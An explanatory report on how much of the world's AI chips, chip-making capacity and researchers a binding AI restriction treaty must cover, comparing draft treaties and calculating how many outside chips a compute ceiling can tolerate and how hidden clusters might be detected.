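# How Much of the World an AI Restriction Must Cover: Computing Power, Chip Supply and Researchers

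## What it means for an AI restriction to cover enough

An AI restriction regime is a set of binding rules that states or firms adopt to forbid or cap some kinds of AI development. None binds the leading AI powers today, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several, mostly because they fear that future systems could help people make weapons or could escape human control. Those bound by the rules are members of the regime, and everyone else is an outsider. The regime works only while outsiders cannot build what members have given up, so its drafters must work out how much of the world it has to cover.

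The drafts differ in what they would forbid. The simplest rule is a size ceiling, which forbids anyone to train an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Other rules would ban systems based on what they can do, such as general-purpose systems that act on their own for long stretches. Others would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Size ceilings appeal to drafters because an inspector can estimate the computation before training starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do. They wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that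 wants a worldwide halt.

A single outsider with enough chips and skill can defeat an AI restriction that everyone else follows. A finished AI model is a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy, and a system able to cause a catastrophe endangers everyone, wherever it was trained. Many other treaties still work when a few countries stay out. If a small country doesn't join an agreement on ozone-destroying gases, for example, the damage is roughly as small as its emissions. An outsider to an AI restriction can also tempt members to quit, since they would see a rival overtaking them. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They guessed that if the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These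 rough figures measure the time to reach the existing frontier, which may be well short of anything catastrophic.

An AI restriction can allow some leakage if it is meant to slow the field down, but not if it is meant to stop a particular system from ever existing. Much of the writing on the subject comes from people who want the second, stricter kind.

### Computing power and why regulators reach for it

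A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed examples through the network, measure its mistakes and adjust the weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

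Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, so a ceiling on FLOP is in practice a ceiling on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed about three times 10^24 FLOP (10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one Nvidia H100 chip 32 years at half its top speed, and 10,000 of them a little more than a day.

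The H100 is an AI chip, a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor supply it with weights and data fast enough to keep it busy. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares speeds on 8-bit numbers and the MIRI draft uses 16-bit numbers, but this seldom changes the ratio much. Both rely on paper specifications, and real performance can differ.

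AI needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for building a regime around chips, which is that they are easier to control. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, large collections of them need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of power, and nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one user occupies it. Data and algorithms spread by copying, and no government can reliably recall them once they are published; the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and free societies rightly limit how far a state may control it.

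The chip supply chain is also very narrow. A chokepoint is a production step that so few firms can perform that they can cut others off. The textbook case is EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Governments use chokepoints through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell listed goods to listed buyers or countries. The United States already applies such controls to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these controls have limits, since some narrow systems, including military ones, could be dangerous while needing so little computation that rules about large clusters would miss them.

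There is a bigger gap in chip control, and it comes from the difference between making a model and running it. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single small cluster can run the result. Barnett, one of the MIRI treaty's drafters, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold such a model, with a little room to spare. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty likens a cluster of sixteen to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. (Running one copy is cheap. Running thousands of copies at once is another matter.)

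This makes open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, hard for any regime to control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall them and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of a model that runs only on a company's servers. Outsiders who could never have trained such a model can use it the day it is released. If the regime was meant to prevent the model itself, inspectors now have to look for a dozen chips instead of ten thousand.

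### Members, shares and what is left outside

When people say that an agreement covers enough of the world, they may mean any of three quantities, and the same agreement can cover enough by one measure and too little by another.

The crudest measure of coverage is membership, the number of states that have signed. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, nearly every state. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Membership is an even worse measure for AI, because chips are so unevenly spread. A treaty that bound 150 countries with few chips would cover hardly any computing power. Signatures from states with no chips would still be useful, because such a state could host a foreign company's data centre or take in researchers whose own governments had banned their work.

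In this report, coverage means the percentage of the world's AI chips, chip-making capacity or top researchers that falls under the rules. This measure weights a country with a million chips according to its share of the world's total. However, a percentage doesn't show how much remains outside the rules in absolute terms.

For chips, that remainder is outside compute, meaning the computing power that outsiders can use for AI, wherever the chips are. It includes smuggled chips and those in an outsider's own data centres. It also includes chips in a member's data centre that an outsider rents over the internet, if the rules don't restrict what tenants do. A member that cheats adds to the problem, because its hidden chips go uninspected, just as an outsider's do.

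A restriction can cover most of the world's chips and still leave outsiders enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose the world has 100 identical chips, and five of them can complete a forbidden run in a year. If members hold 90 chips, outsiders have ten, enough for two such runs at once. To leave outsiders with too few for even one, members must hold more than 95. If a forbidden run took 50 chips, members would only need to hold more than 50. In general, if the world has T chips and the run needs N, coverage must exceed 1 − N/T.

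Suppose the world now grows to 1,000 chips and coverage rises to 98 percent. Outsiders then have 20 chips instead of ten, enough for four forbidden runs, and the coverage needed to stop them has risen to more than 99.5 percent. Scher and colleagues argue that with real chips, too, the risk comes from the absolute number that nobody monitors, whatever their share of the total. This seems clearly right for a regime that must prevent a single event. If a regime aims only to keep members ahead of outsiders, the share is also useful, because it helps indicate who would win a race.

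The case leaves out some facts that favor the regime and others that weaken it. Ten chips held by ten rival owners are not a cluster, although engineers are getting better at distributed training, which links separate sites into one run. Outsiders also need electricity, data and skilled people. But an outsider with a single chip could finish the run in five years if nobody stopped it. The number of chips needed also falls over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation that a given level of ability requires. The estimates that Barnett collects for this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a run that needs five chips now would need fewer than two within a year.

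Worse, nobody knows the true value of N. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling below the scale of the leading models of 2025 because they couldn't say at what scale models become dangerous. That choice is defensible, but it means the required coverage depends as much on how much risk is acceptable as on facts about chips.

### Chips that exist and chips still to be made

The discussion so far treats the world's chips as a single total. An analysis of restrictions that work through the supply chain must separate the stock of existing chips from the flow of new ones that factories make each year. A government that controls a chokepoint can use it to deny outsiders new chips, but not to control the chips they already own.

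People disagree about how much this matters. The stock had reached more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. Some people conclude that a regime can ignore old chips and wait for new, monitored ones to far outnumber them, but that would reduce only the old chips' share of the total, not the amount of computing they can do. In the invented case, the outsiders' ten chips would still be enough for two forbidden runs even if members built another 10,000.

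Old chips are also less of a handicap under a restriction than in an open market. A company with five-year-old chips normally loses to rivals with better ones. If those rivals have agreed to stop, the company only needs chips that can reach the forbidden size, and old chips can do that as well as ever until they break.

Chips wear out, so cutting off new supply gradually shrinks the stock that outsiders already hold. Suppose the outsiders' ten chips each last five years, and two fail every year without replacement. After three years four are left, too few for a training run that needs five. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the same run then needs only about a fifth of a chip, and the four remaining chips can do more than the original ten could at the start. Algorithmic progress at that rate far outpaces chip failure, which is one reason why the MIRI draft restricts research as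 well as hardware. The historical rates of improvement come from an industry that was spending heavily, so progress might well slow once the biggest laboratories stopped, though nobody knows by how much.

The difference between stock and flow also explains why drafters worry more about sales of factory equipment than sales of chips. A shipment of chips adds to an outsider's stock once, and its effect fades over a few years, whereas equipment gives the outsider its own flow of chips, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues would therefore let members trade chips with a presumption of approval but require specific consent for every transfer of chip-making machines, even between members.

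Restricting the existing stock of chips requires finding and monitoring them. Barnett considers this much harder than tracking new production, and it requires the cooperation of whichever government controls the territory where the chips are, or a way to force it. Threatening to cut off the supply of new chips might be enough to win most countries' cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes that the states controlling the chip supply chain withhold advanced chips from "compute havens", places where developers might otherwise go to escape the rules. A country that imports all its chips has good reason to take such a threat seriously.

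China is the hard case because it already has a large stock of AI chips and is building a supply chain to make more. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and their allies control most of the chokepoints in chip production. If China stays outside the restriction, can they keep the computing power outside it below what a forbidden system needs, mainly by limiting the flow of new chips?

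## Who would have to join under the existing proposals

The most detailed draft treaty makes China a founding member. Other proposals start with the few countries that control chip production, or with middle powers, which are economically important countries with little chance of leading the AI race, such as France, Canada and Japan. Some of these plans would halt frontier AI and others would only regulate it, so comparing their membership lists makes little sense without also comparing their rules.

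### The United States and China as founders

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit.

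Owners would also have to move any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site, where inspectors would monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. It would take sixteen H100s about two years to reach the ceiling.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. Every other member would be bound by rules it could not vote on, and the Council could amend the treaty without its consent. A French or Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that a small Council can react quickly. They concede that the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and rich or well-armed states generally, will join only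 if it serves their interests, and they leave room to add seats. But MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the two countries. France, which has nuclear weapons and an AI industry, would have good reason to refuse those terms.

Taiwan is also indispensable, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. But Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China, which regards it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could instead open its chip factories to inspectors under an arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

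The treaty would constrain its two founders less than anyone else. Members could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it, so either founder could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own spies and satellites. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It is hard to see why a superpower that had decided to race would comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and accepted sanctions in order to have its bomb.

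Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a treaty that leaves AI chips in place gives a defector a head start. A country that broke out could start very soon, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if members had scrapped their chips and chip factories. The draft would let the Council cap yearly chip production to stop members from stockpiling chips for a breakout. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each founder permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

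The draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities that are building superintelligence, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. That threat might work on a small country, but attacking either founder would risk a nuclear war. The plan therefore assumes that both founders' governments will come to believe that superintelligence would kill their own people, whoever built it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They sketch a gradual route in which the two governments first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, then exchange confidential information about their strongest systems and warn each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

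### A halt for everyone that only some have signed

Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", because otherwise the next developer would catch up in months or, at best, a couple of years. But MIRI argues in a separate essay on countries that don't join that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker".

MIRI's plan would ban building superintelligence anywhere in the world, but it can start without every country signing. A country that has no large stock of AI chips, cannot make them and cannot rent them without supervision has little chance of building superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. The plan therefore starts with a core of countries that can deny these things to everyone else, and aims for membership at least as wide as the NPT's. MIRI counts Taiwan and the Netherlands in the core because of their place in the supply chain, and calls it vital that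 countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

China belongs to the core on both grounds, since it has many chips and is trying to copy every step of making them. MIRI's most confident claim, that no outsider could produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, explicitly assumes a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies. In the essay, MIRI defends a partial coalition that leaves out countries like North Korea, and the argument doesn't carry over to one that leaves out China.

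Members would refuse by default to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres at first, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. Members could later stop this too. Countries that joined could buy chips and use members' clusters for permitted work, and poorer members would get technical help. Countries that refused to join would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and finally sabotage.

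MIRI also explains why even a country with few chips causes problems if it stays outside the treaty. Monitoring it costs money. A member could hide a forbidden project on its territory, and even the suspicion of this would reduce trust among the other members. Its companies, free of the rules, could undercut companies in member states, and those companies would then lobby their governments to leave the treaty or never join. Researchers might also move there, so the treaty would forbid members' citizens to help with banned research anywhere. These problems would be minor if three countries stayed outside, but might make the treaty fail if eighty did.

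### The suppliers' cartel

A plan by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would need far fewer founders. His July 2025 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without approved safety rules. A new International AI Agency would write the standards and check that states met them. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part as suppliers, and all other states would join as customers.

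Under the agreement, a country with approved rules could go on training larger and larger models, subject to tests and audits. Belfield starts the extra scrutiny at about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training outright. He would build the system in steps, beginning with a register of advanced chips that could be compiled from reports by just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Suppliers would then record who is responsible for each chip at every sale, and later build in features that reveal a chip's location or let the authorities switch it off. In the last step, they would stop supplying states that refuse the safeguards.

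Belfield argues that the suppliers would stick together because they already cooperate on export controls, and because a government that has put its own AI companies under strict rules won't want to supply a competitor that has none. Importers would comply to keep buying chips. Belfield says that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since a company needs each new generation to stay at the frontier. But an outsider that only wants to build a system of one fixed, dangerous size can use old chips. The Secure Chips Agreement is therefore much better at spreading safety rules among countries that want to sell AI services than at preventing anyone from ever building a particular system.

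Belfield expects the agency to start as a club of American allies. He thinks China would probably stay out because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at the existing export controls, and allied fears of Chinese spying. He still thinks the agreement would treat China better than the export controls in force when he wrote, which cut it off from advanced chips whatever it did. Under the agreement, China could gain access by accepting safeguards and letting others verify them. He doesn't claim to know whether China would open its data centres to an agency founded by its rivals.

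If China declines to join, the plan depends on China being unable to supply itself with advanced chips. Belfield judged that Chinese self-sufficiency in these chips was years or even decades away and that smuggling was fairly small. He also assumed that frontier AI would keep needing larger training runs, and said that his proposals would be much less appealing if algorithms became much more efficient or if developers learned to spread a run over many sites. He expected trouble from customers as well, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent having to earn their chips.

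### Starting with allies or middle powers

Belfield would go further and have the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, in a partnership with companies such as Nvidia, ASML, OpenAI and Anthropic. The project would carry out the largest training runs in a few secure facilities and gradually absorb competing projects. He considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because AI has so many military uses and the partners could steal the models. Agreements with adversaries come last in his plan. Until then, the project would restrain Western companies but not Chinese ones, except to the extent that export controls work.

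Belfield expected the cost of training to draw companies into this partnership. By 2030, he thought, a leading training run might need a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so even the largest companies would be risking their future on it and would welcome partners. That incentive now looks weak. According to Brookings, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to spend more than $700 billion between them on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Companies that can raise such sums don't need Dutch or Canadian public money. Allied governments would have to offer something else, such as chips, electricity or legal permission, or the United States would have to compel its companies to take part. Belfield ranks the allied project as less feasible than a purely private or purely national one,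 though he prefers it on most other counts.

Some campaigners want middle powers to begin without either superpower. In one version, the coalition would not need any particular country to start, though it would eventually need both superpowers. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. It would then restrict trade with any country that pursued dangerous AI research outside the rules, starting with AI hardware and software and rising, if necessary, to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty simultaneously, so that the United States or China could not easily single one out for retaliation. As the coalition grew, each superpower could hurt the other by joining, and both might eventually prefer to be members.

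However, the entry conditions are a poor measure of leverage over AI. Germany, India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil and Spain together would meet both, without TSMC, ASML or the Korean companies that make high-bandwidth memory. Such a coalition could impose high economic costs on the United States and China, but it would have little direct control over their supply of chips. A much smaller group of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would meet neither condition but have far more leverage over AI.

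The four suppliers depend on American protection or American markets, and Washington could offer each of them a separate deal. The suppliers could also use their leverage for purposes other than a halt. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and to build up industries that complement it, including semiconductors. A government that takes this advice may prefer to trade its position in the supply chain for access to the best American models rather than risk that position to support a halt.

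Other proposals would place most of the world's frontier computing power in a few sites under an international organisation. In one design, the organisation would develop AI there under supervision, and a minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch the chips off. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, in which France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries, both important to war, under a common authority. Its founders had their own coal and steel to pool, whereas most of the chips belong to American and Chinese companies. European governments could set up a similar body for computing power, but it would govern very little until the American and Chinese governments agreed to hand over control.

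### Nuclear treaties and wartime alliances

Nearly all these plans borrow from nuclear arms control. The Secure Chips Agreement copies Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless it goes under IAEA safeguards. Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear supplies. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

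The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is less encouraging for a plan without China. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967 because both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. China already had nuclear weapons by then and did not join until 1992. The treaty survived China's absence because one more nuclear power did not defeat its purpose, but a ban on superintelligence could not survive without China.

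MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) raises a further objection to the nuclear comparison. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology from terrorists and unstable governments but lets the great powers keep it, whereas the MIRI treaty would deny it to the great powers as well. The essay therefore compares the treaty to a wartime alliance between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, who had always loathed communism, sided with the Soviet Union within hours of the German invasion. Such alliances also show how much governments will spend when they feel threatened. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its yearly output.

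The comparison with wartime alliances is evidence against the claim that rivals like America and China could never cooperate on something that requires such large sacrifices. But the timing of those alliances weakens the comparison. The Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain and oil until June 1941, and changed sides because Germany invaded. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, governments that wait for an equally clear attack will act too late. MIRI admits that the threat is not yet clear and is not external like a hostile army, but expects it to become clearer with time.

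An AI treaty also differs from a wartime alliance in that each member could build the very thing the treaty exists to prevent, and might hope to control it. Alliances against a common enemy seldom outlast the threat. The Chinese civil war, for example, resumed soon after Japan's defeat. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last for decades if necessary, but the better it works, the fewer alarming new systems will appear to remind members why they joined.

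## Calculating how much computing power can be left outside

The number of countries a restriction must cover depends on the size of the training runs it forbids. A ban on runs above 10^28 FLOP can still work if outsiders have three million chips in total, but a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP fails if they have four hundred. These numbers come from a short calculation whose inputs can be changed, not from a published estimate.

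An outsider's computing budget is the product of four quantities: the number of H100-equivalents it can use (N), the top speed of each in FLOP per second (P), the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice (u, for utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds (T).

Budget = N × P × u × T

For the outsider to stay below a forbidden size F, its budget must be less than F. Rearranging gives the largest number of chips that members can safely leave outside:

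N < F ÷ (P × u × T)

If the world's stock is S chips, members must hold more than 1 − N/S of it.

Suppose P is 10^15, roughly an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, and u is 0.4, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing F by that gives the middle column of the table. The last column assumes a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the Epoch AI count that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses.

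| Forbidden size of run (FLOP) | Most chips that can stay outside | Share that members must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 99.998% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 99.98% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 99.84% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 98.4% |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 84% |

Four of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a hard ceiling. The MIRI draft sets it at 10^24 FLOP, the draft by Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and the drafts by Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre at 10^27. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5. The two loosest drafts would permit runs about fifteen times that size, while the MIRI draft would forbid runs one-sixtieth that size.

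An outsider with a tenth of the world's chips has two million and can perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That is six times the ceiling in the loosest drafts but below 10^28.

The same formula shows why the MIRI draft lets people keep sixteen H100s without registering them. In a year, sixteen chips can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the draft's ceiling, so they would need five years to reach it. (Using 8-bit numbers, at half their top speed, they would need two years.) But the same chips would take six months to use up the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows for further training of older models, and less than three weeks to pass 10^22 FLOP, above which every run needs approval. To enforce those two lower limits, the regime would have to rely on other methods, such as interviews and whistleblowers.

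### How better methods shrink the safe number

Better training methods reduce the computation that a dangerous system needs, so a fixed ceiling becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, models trained at their ceiling will be more capable, perhaps much more, than models of that size were in 2025. F therefore has to fall every year if the restriction is to keep preventing the same system.

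If methods improve threefold a year, a rate chosen for illustration, then after three years 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^27 today. The safe number of outside chips falls from 320,000 to about 12,000, and in a world with 20 million chips, the share that must be covered rises from 98.4 to 99.94 percent. A regime that also restricts research might slow this improvement. For a regime like MIRI's, Rahman assumes that methods still improve by 50 percent a year. That would allow about 95,000 outside chips after three years and require coverage of 99.5 percent.

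The world's total AI computing capacity is also growing, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. If that continued for three years alongside threefold progress in methods, the 12,000 safe chips would be one in 60,000 of the world's stock, and a ban that needs 98.4 percent coverage today would need 99.998 percent. A restriction would presumably slow the growth in chips, but the number that could safely be left outside would still be 12,000.

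### Patient, divided and busy outsiders

Ninety days is a plausible length for a company in a race, but an outsider whose rivals have agreed to stop can take longer. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, the efficiency of methods, and spending. A developer who waits a day loses a day of computing, but starts with slightly better chips and methods and more money. If the run is long enough, the day's improvement more than makes up for the lost computing, so the developer does better by waiting. At recent growth rates the formula gives about four and a half months. For a MIRI-style regime, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in hardware, 50 percent in methods and 3 percent in spending, which gives 740 days.

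Each chip does eight times as much work in 740 days as in 90, so the safe number of chips falls to an eighth. Under a 10^27 ceiling, that means 39,000 chips instead of 320,000. An outsider that can't buy new chips or raise more money has even less reason to wait, because only its methods improve. If they improve by 50 percent a year, a run of about two and a half years would be justified under the formula.

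The value chosen for P also favours the regime. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers as 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about twice the speed in the worked example. If outsiders can train with 8-bit numbers, every figure in the middle column halves. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes the 8-bit speed, 40 percent utilisation and a 740-day run, and finds that about 20,000 H100s would be enough for 10^27 FLOP. Keeping outsiders below that number would take 99.9 percent coverage. Together, the longer run and the 8-bit speed cut the number of chips that can safely be left outside about sixteenfold.

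Other assumptions in the example are too pessimistic. It treats all outside chips as one pool, although their owners may be rivals. If ten owners held equal shares and never cooperated, members could leave ten times as many chips outside, or 3.2 million under a 10^27 ceiling. But holdings are very uneven, owners can rent chips to each other, and their governments can seize the chips. It is therefore safer to apply N to the largest group of outsiders that might plausibly work together.

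Outside chips may also be spread across many buildings. Developers prefer to train in one place because the chips constantly exchange results, but Rahman finds that separate clusters, each too small to need registration, could together exceed the existing and proposed limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such training keeps growing, regulators could lose the ability to see the largest runs within a decade, though it is unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the frontier. Scattered training is less efficient than training in one place, so the outsider needs more chips. The outsider also needs more people, and Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a very scattered network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

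Many chips are already in use for other work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the recommendation systems of Chinese apps such as Douyin and Taobao use 30,000 H100-equivalents, and that government surveillance, military-related and industrial uses take 45,000, though its author has little confidence in the second figure. Together these are less than 4 percent of a stock of two million. Chatbots and other services presumably use many more. If half of all outside chips were permanently in use, the number that could safely be left outside would double. But a government that believed the forbidden system would decide its future could pause some of these services for three months and use their chips.

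Wear makes little difference to a single training run. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, it had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, or one per chip every five or six years. If nobody repaired or replaced anything during a 740-day run, failures at that rate would reduce the outsider's computing by about a sixth. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* reports that companies have used each generation of AI chips for frontier training for roughly four years. They probably switch more because newer chips are appealing than because old ones break down, so that figure is a poor guide to how long an outsider that can't get newer chips could keep using its old ones.

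### How many chips could stay hidden

The calculation so far assumes that members know what outsiders have and that members have declared all their own chips. Any chips a member hides count against the same N. Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough upper bound for how many could go missing. Epoch AI's records link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips untraced. If one hidden project had them all, it could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

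A lower estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the pace of AI development. The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips using sales records and the visibility of large data centres, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. The missing 1.5 percent of today's stock would be 300,000 chips. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, just under the ceiling in the loosest drafts, and they would pass it a week later.

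The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better ones) and gain a decisive military advantage. The two results are compatible because a run of 10^27 FLOP breaks a rule but may be a long way from producing a system that can overpower other countries. Someone who trusts the ten-year estimate can accept many more outside chips than the table allows. But the estimate depends on a forecast of how AI research would go with few chips, which is far harder to check than the multiplication behind the table.

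Losses under the existing export controls have been on a similar scale. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. That median is twice the amount that can be left outside under a 10^27 ceiling. A treaty with inspectors in the factories and data centres should lose fewer chips than export controls do, but the smuggled chips would already be missing when it began.

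Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should concentrate on following chips from the factory and rely less on searching for secret data centres. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored building, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of a regime to fail as ceilings on computing power are lowered, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

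They judge that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. They can't rule out that an owner could hide a site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

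By the formula, 10,000 chips can perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or 2.6 × 10^26 in 740 days. Satellites therefore can't enforce a ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, and a developer willing to train for longer than 90 days could evade them at 10^26. They are more useful at 10^27, where a 90-day run needs 320,000 chips. But a 740-day run needs only about 39,000, a number that Koopmanschap and Barten think someone might hide.

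Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American households. Power companies already look for loads of this kind. Sacramento's utility sent the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the electricity entering its local lines with what customers' meters recorded, and cut theft by more than 80 percent. Cannabis growers were responsible for much of that theft.

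A cluster that shares a meter with a large factory would not stand out in the same way, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year in the United States would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site of a scattered 10^26 FLOP run within two years. For a 10^25 FLOP run, the number rises to about 24,000, close to the 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety regulator OSHA does each year. Under less favorable assumptions about where small clusters could sit, the estimates rise to about 6,700 and 40,000 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they occupy fewer sites. At 10^24 FLOP, there are so few sites that inspectors would have to visit most of the candidate buildings in the country.

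Training faster does little to help a developer avoid detection. Finishing in a quarter of the time takes four times as many chips, and therefore about four times as many sites, so random inspections at a steady rate have about the same chance of finding at least one of them before the run ends.

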